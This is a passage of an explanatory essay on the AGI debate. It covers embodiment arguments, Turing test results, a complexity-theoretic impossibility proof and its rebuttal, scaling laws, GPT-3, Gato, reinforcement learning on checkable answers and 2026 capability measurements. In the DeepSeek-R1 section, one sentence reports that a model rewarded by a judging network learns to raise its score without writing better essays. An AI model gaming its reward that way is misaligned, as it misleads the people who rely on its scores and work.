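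Finally, Fjelland argues that understanding people requires living among them. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients have nightmares and suicidal thoughts, believe that people who mean to hurt them are watching, and all get worse despite his efforts. His office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp, and that fact explains the patients better than any amount of brain chemistry could. We can partly put ourselves in their place because we also live in a material and social world. Fjelland concludes that computers can never have human-like intelligence because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act.

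The step about causes is weak even on Fjelland's own examples. Snow suspected the water because of death records, before he touched the pump. No trial assigned people to smoke for decades, and Fjelland himself says that researchers had to rely on correlations between smoking and cancer while trying to keep everything else equal. The replies to Pearl apply here too, since a program can learn from written accounts of experiments. Some programs also act, if only on a simulated world or another computer, and Fjelland would need to explain why those actions don't count.

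Roszak's story is better, but it seems to support both sides. Readers who have never been near a concentration camp learn the decisive fact from one sentence of text, which a language model could also read. The story can't settle whether the model would then understand the patients, which is the point in dispute.

### Turing tests and robots

Fjelland did make a testable claim, that computers can't pass Alan Turing's test because they are not in the world. In the test, which dates from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Fjelland reached this conclusion after trying Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual contest based on the test five times. He asked it whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb, as any child could.

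In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test with nearly 300 people. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing.

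Much of GPT-4.5's success came from its manner, since it convinced judges only 36% of the time without the instructions to play a shy young person. The conversations were also short. Turing had written of five minutes of questioning, but experts given an afternoon might be much better at identifying the program. As with Levesque's trophy and suitcase, passing is weaker evidence that a program understands than failing was that it didn't. Still, the result contradicts Fjelland's claim that a program with no body or childhood could not pass, at least for the five-minute version.

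His argument has held up better for physical skills, which Moravec had observed are harder to give computers than reasoning. In 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, which is close to Chollet's example of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, though the robots often made mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* reports a February 2026 interview in which the physicist Giorgio Parisi said that AI's knowledge of the physical world was worse than a mouse's.

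This argument is a reason to think that a machine with the full range of human abilities is further off than one would guess from chatbots, but not that it is impossible. *There’s a bad argument against AGI risk that goes kinda like this*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that if intelligence needs a body, people can train AI in robot bodies. A robot could also spend years learning among people, and Fjelland gives no separate reason why that could never make up for the lack of a human childhood and culture.

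### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues base their argument on how long it would take a machine to learn to behave like a person, not on whether it has a body. They grant that human thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

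In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might show in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that, for a new situation $s$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$,

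$$P(A\text{'s behaviour is in } B_s) \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of behaviours in } B_s}{\text{number of behaviours in } B} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would be acceptable. If there are four possible behaviours and one is acceptable, it is 25%. The extra term $\epsilon(n)$ may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of $n$. With situations of 1,000 bits and $\epsilon(n) = 1/n^2$, the program would need to be right only 25.0001% of the time. Dr. Ingenia herself needs to succeed only with a probability that is similarly small but not negligible.

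Even so, van Rooij and colleagues say the task is intractable. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. For a problem of size $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, but $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, which would take a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second about 40,000 years. Their proof shows that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

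The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which does not involve people. The solver gets example strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable in the same sense.

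Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and test the program it returned on fresh examples. If, after enough repetitions, a program did noticeably better than chance, that would show that the first case held. Otherwise, the second did. The method would therefore provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. On the usual assumption, there is no such way, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

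Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, because real engineers have worse data than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia and presumably face a harder problem. They argue that any system built soon will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like hasn't tested it hard enough. That last claim makes their conclusion hard to refute by experiment, so the case for it depends largely on their proof.

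### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ describes human behaviour. In the proof, Dr. Ingenia's method must also work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, which computer scientists had more or less known since the 1980s.

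He shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128. These tasks are feasible because their data have structure that a suitable learner can exploit, as convolutional filters do with pictures.

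Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Guerzhoy mentions, for example, that a player's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Go provides a test of learning from human behaviour. AlphaGo's first network predicted more than half of experts' moves in new positions, while a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that Go is a small, fixed domain and human life isn't. But then the difficulty would have to come from something specific to human life, and the theorem includes nothing of that kind.

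One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as computing a cryptographic hash function. A patient person could do this with pen and paper, but the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn it from examples. Guerzhoy answers that if the records include the person's intermediate steps, the learning may become much easier. If the records leave them out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting someone's coded messages without the secret key. He argues only that the question is open, and doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

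Evolution is hard to reconcile with stronger claims of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If producing human-level language were intractable for every physical process, then either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their theorem covers only learning from records of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked. But that answer leaves open the possibility that engineers could succeed some other way.

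Guerzhoy also sorts the arguments against language models by what they would have to prove: that no computer could do the task, that it would take too long, that the networks can't represent the solution, or that they can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Many of the arguments, including Pearl's, are of the last kind, even when critics present them as limits in principle. None of them has a valid proof, so for now the best evidence about what a network can learn from text comes from training one.

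## What language models did to both sides of the argument, from 2018

In 2018 OpenAI trained the first of its GPT models to predict the next word in a large collection of books. Its successors could do far more kinds of tasks than any game-playing agent, which strengthened the case that AGI was achievable. But they learned most of these abilities from human writing and very little from reward, which didn't fit the plan DeepMind's researchers had described.

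### Predicting the next word

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make the token that did come next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. If the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11.

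Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well takes some knowledge of nearly everything people write about. Geography helps with "The capital of France is", and knowing French helps with a page that repeats each sentence in French. A model can also predict fairly well by learning which words tend to occur together, so good predictions don't prove that it has properly learned any geography or French.

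OpenAI had to retrain the first GPT separately for each task, which produced a set of narrow models much like DeepMind's 49 Atari players. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from web pages. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it showed that one language model could do several tasks without any change to its weights. It did them badly, though. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this approach had answered only 4% of the questions in one collection. On a test of conversation about a passage, it scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best system.

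### Scaling laws

Whether GPT-2 was a curiosity or a beginning depended on what would happen to larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The average error per token, $L$, fell along smooth curves:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

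Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the amount of computation. Each formula holds when the other two quantities don't limit the model's performance. The constants in the numerators depend on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens.

With their value of $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ for $N_c$, a model with 1.5 billion weights should have an error of 2.30 and one with 175 billion an error of 1.60. This drop in error corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from 10% to 20%. The network's shape hardly mattered, as Sutton would have expected. Making it up to 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the error by only a few percent. The gains also carried over to text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. Models did somewhat worse on this text, but by a roughly constant amount, much as the networks that Recht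 and colleagues tested did on new photographs.

But the returns diminish quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the error by only a few percent. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves bending but said they must flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

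They also advised spending most of any extra computation on larger models. With ten times as much, the best model would have about 5.4 times as many weights but need only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team revised this with a formula that includes the error no model can remove:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that $E$ is the error of an ideal model, the second term comes from the network's finite size, and the third comes from training it on a finite amount of text. DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, beat a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computation. Error still fell smoothly with scale, but companies had been dividing their computation badly between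 weights and text.

None of these formulas shows how low a model's error must be before it can do a particular job. OpenAI was betting that its models' useful abilities would improve along with their predictions.

### GPT-3 and in-context learning

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 and far more than Kaplan and colleagues had tested. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from its input.

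Given the input "t!r.e/e = tree, b.r!i/c.k = brick, c/l!o.u.d =", a good enough predictor of text will continue with "cloud", removing the stray symbols without being told the rule. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as fitted into its input of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. On a general-knowledge quiz it got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score matched the best systems that also had to answer without looking anything up, even though those systems had been trained for the quiz. On the conversation test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with an instruction alone, compared with 55 for GPT-2.

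Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. Their training text may explain how they learned to use examples. A web page often contains a run of similar items, such as a list of sums or translations, and working out the pattern helps a model predict the next item. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned to adapt in a similar way, by attempting each of many tasks several times. DeepMind had to build a generator for those tasks, whereas the web text used to train GPT-3 already contained such lists.

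In-context learning addresses two of the complaints about DQN, since a person can change GPT-3's goal with a sentence, and the same network can translate, do sums and answer questions. It is weaker evidence that the model learns new things quickly. Brown and colleagues say they don't know whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. In Chollet's terms, recognising a task would take little intelligence, because the model would already have the skill. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition, which looks more like learning. But it did poorly on some tests, including one on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

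### Gato

DeepMind tried to give agents the same breadth. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presents Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice since DQN of using the same design for every task but separate weights for each.

Gato works by turning everything into tokens. It cuts pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gives each button press or movement of a robot's joint a number. The network then predicts the next token, as a language model does. If the input is a game of Breakout, the predicted token is a button press, which the program then carries out. Gato learned to imitate recorded play, mostly by agents that each had to be trained on a single game first, using reinforcement learning.

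Gato reached at least half the score of the specialist for each task on more than 450 of 604 tasks. In Atari, it matched or beat the average person on 23 of 51 games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so learning many kinds of task seems to have made a network this small less skilled. Reed and colleagues had kept it small so it could control a robot in real time.

They also tested transfer on four tasks left out of the training. Gato's input of 1,024 tokens was too short to hold a useful demonstration, so they adjusted the weights for each new task. Earlier training helped with every task except the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. Transfer worked much better with the robot. Gato had only practised putting red blocks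 on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network without the earlier training, though Gato's practice also included some simulated examples.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. Later projects mostly started from a model already trained on text and pictures. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such model, which handled games, robots and computer screens, and matched or beat some specialist systems. In simulated rooms that were new to it, it picked up the right object 83% of the time. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several more agents that can both use software and move around. DeepMind had sought this breadth by training agents with rewards, but it came more easily to networks first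 trained on large amounts of text.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning returned as a second stage of training. Companies first used it to make chatbots more helpful. People compared pairs of answers, another network learned to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model got its reward from that network. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning could also make a model much better at mathematics and programming, but OpenAI published few details.

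*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, described training a language model on problems whose answers a program could check. The model was rewarded when its answer to a mathematical problem matched the known one or its code passed a set of tests. The only other reward, which had the same weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The method did not prescribe how the model should reason.

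For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Each answer with reward $r_i$ then gets a score that compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. DQN had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where random moves never reached a reward. A language model avoids this on many problems because it has been trained on so much text that it already gets some answers right.

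DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote about 5.3 million answers during this training. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it answered each question several times and took the most common answer. The average entrant scored well below that. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being told to.

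R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did not write very well, so DeepSeek used a longer process with human examples to make R1, the version meant for the public. Guo and colleagues say that the method depends on a reliable checker. If another network judges the answers, as it must for an essay, the model eventually learns to get higher scores without writing better essays. They also report that the original language model had been trained on plenty of mathematical reasoning from the web, including pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was therefore much further from a blank slate than AlphaZero, which had been given no examples of good play.

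### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, a measure that gives a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any answer is right.

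Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on competition problems it had not trained on:

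| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training adds no new reasoning ability and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They found the same pattern with code and with problems that include pictures. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, the original model solved 23 with enough attempts and the trained one solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

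A model can guess the right number by luck in 256 attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In most cases, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success on coding problems, because the code has to pass many tests.

The claim that training adds little seems better supported than the claim that it takes something away. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods on the same competition problems, three very slightly raised the score for 256 attempts. On an easier test, all six did. Their models were also small, and most of the training was short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training let a small model solve problems that the original had failed at every attempt.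 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training on problems in a planned order, or curriculum.

I also doubt that reliability and ability are as separate as they seem in this dispute. If a job has 100 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000, so in practice it can't do the job. A second model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish more than a third of its attempts. It can't do any individual step that the first model can't, but an employer would say that it can do a job the first can't.

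Yue and colleagues think the difference from Go is the number of choices. A Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, so AlphaGo Zero could start by playing at random and still find good ones. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer, and random text almost never solves a problem. Training on human writing makes the search possible but also keeps it close to what people have written. They suggest that agents which act repeatedly and see the results might get further.

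### What the systems could do by October 2026

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The trend is very steep, but the models still fail half the time at these lengths, and the tasks have clearer goals than most jobs.

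Progress in mathematics has been even faster. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch then declared the test too easy to be useful. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Epoch had corrected or removed faulty problems in between. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI said the rest could contain errors.

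R1's kind of training needs answers that are easy to check, as they are in mathematics and code. Models have done less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

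Memory is another weak point. A model loses what it learned in context once the input is gone, because its weights haven't changed. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage in 2025, the same as GPT-4. Developers work around this by having models keep notes, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the memory features it could use. Notes help a model remember facts, but it is less clear that they can replace the way people get better at a job by doing it.

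### Whether AGI has arrived

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that machines already have human-level intelligence. They reason that "general" can't mean good at everything, because no person can do everything, and that we judge other people to be generally intelligent by what they do. Language models converse, write, program and solve hard mathematical problems, which would be plenty of evidence in a person. The four also argue that neither lacking a body nor needing far more data than a child counts against a machine's intelligence.

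The inference from people to machines is the weak part. A person who can solve research problems in mathematics can also remember what a colleague explained the day before. A machine can have one of these abilities without the other, as Legg and Hutter warned when they discussed IQ tests. *A Definition of AGI* tries to address this by testing each ability separately. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total, with 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for vision and for working memory. Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio both put their names to this definition, so people on different sides agree on how to measure at least some of what they dispute.

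The total score is less reliable than the profile of separate scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the theory doesn't dictate how to weight the abilities or adapt human tests to machines, and that the definition leaves out acting independently. Because the ten scores are added, a machine that could never store a new memory could still score 90%. If they were multiplied instead, GPT-5 would get zero. The definition also excludes physical skills, where machines have been weakest.

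Others think language models are the wrong approach altogether. Yann LeCun says they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly by watching it, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is hard to say what that poll implies now, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems was only just spreading at the time and could count as either a current approach or a new one.

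Marcus made his best-known attack on scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He gave the example of GPT-3, which was told that someone had added a spoonful of grape juice to their cranberry juice and continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. He also cited a competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, in which a program of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. As in 2018, he recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation.

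In *Two years later*, Marcus reassessed his own essay. He granted "obvious and immense progress" but found little he would change beyond softening the title. He wrote that scaling had helped but had not solved the problems he had listed, and that language models by themselves were not the answer to AGI. He was generous to himself in places, writing that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo had been selling driverless rides near Phoenix for more than three years. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

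The title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," poorly describes what followed. But he had said scaling was faltering in areas that included reasoning, and the large gains in reasoning came after companies added a new kind of training to next-word prediction. He can also point out that this training relies on symbolic programs to check answers, and today's models often write and run programs to solve problems. The network still does the reasoning, though, and it learned to do so without the built-in symbolic machinery he thought it would need.

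### Computing power or reward

Researchers in the 2010s had two hopes that are easy to confuse. One was that general methods would keep improving with more computing power. The other was that an agent could acquire general intelligence from reward alone, as AlphaZero had learned to play Go.

The first has done very well. The same kind of network, with more computation and text, went from scoring 4% on a set of simple questions to doing research mathematics in about seven years. This progress also took new training methods and a lot of human work on data, as Brooks would insist, but most of that work carried over from one task to the next.

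No system has yet confirmed the second. Every broadly capable model first learned from human writing, and Guo and colleagues attribute much of R1's success to what the original model already contained. Lake and colleagues said in 2016 that a machine needs prior knowledge to learn as people do. They seem to have been right, although the models acquired this knowledge from text and nobody had to build it in.

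Sutton doesn't regard language models as a victory for his "Bitter Lesson". In a 2025 interview he called them a dead end, because they imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against which to check whether they are right. That spring, he and David Silver had argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data would soon run short and that agents would have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then produced 100 million more by trial and error.

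AlphaProof went far beyond its human examples, but it started from them, and a program could check every proof. So far, reward has worked best for improving models that have already learned a great deal. Silver and Sutton may still be right about the next stage, since agents that act for months and learn from what happens would address the weakness in memory. These agents would also need a reliable reward for work that no program can check, and Guo and colleagues say that finding one is still an open problem.
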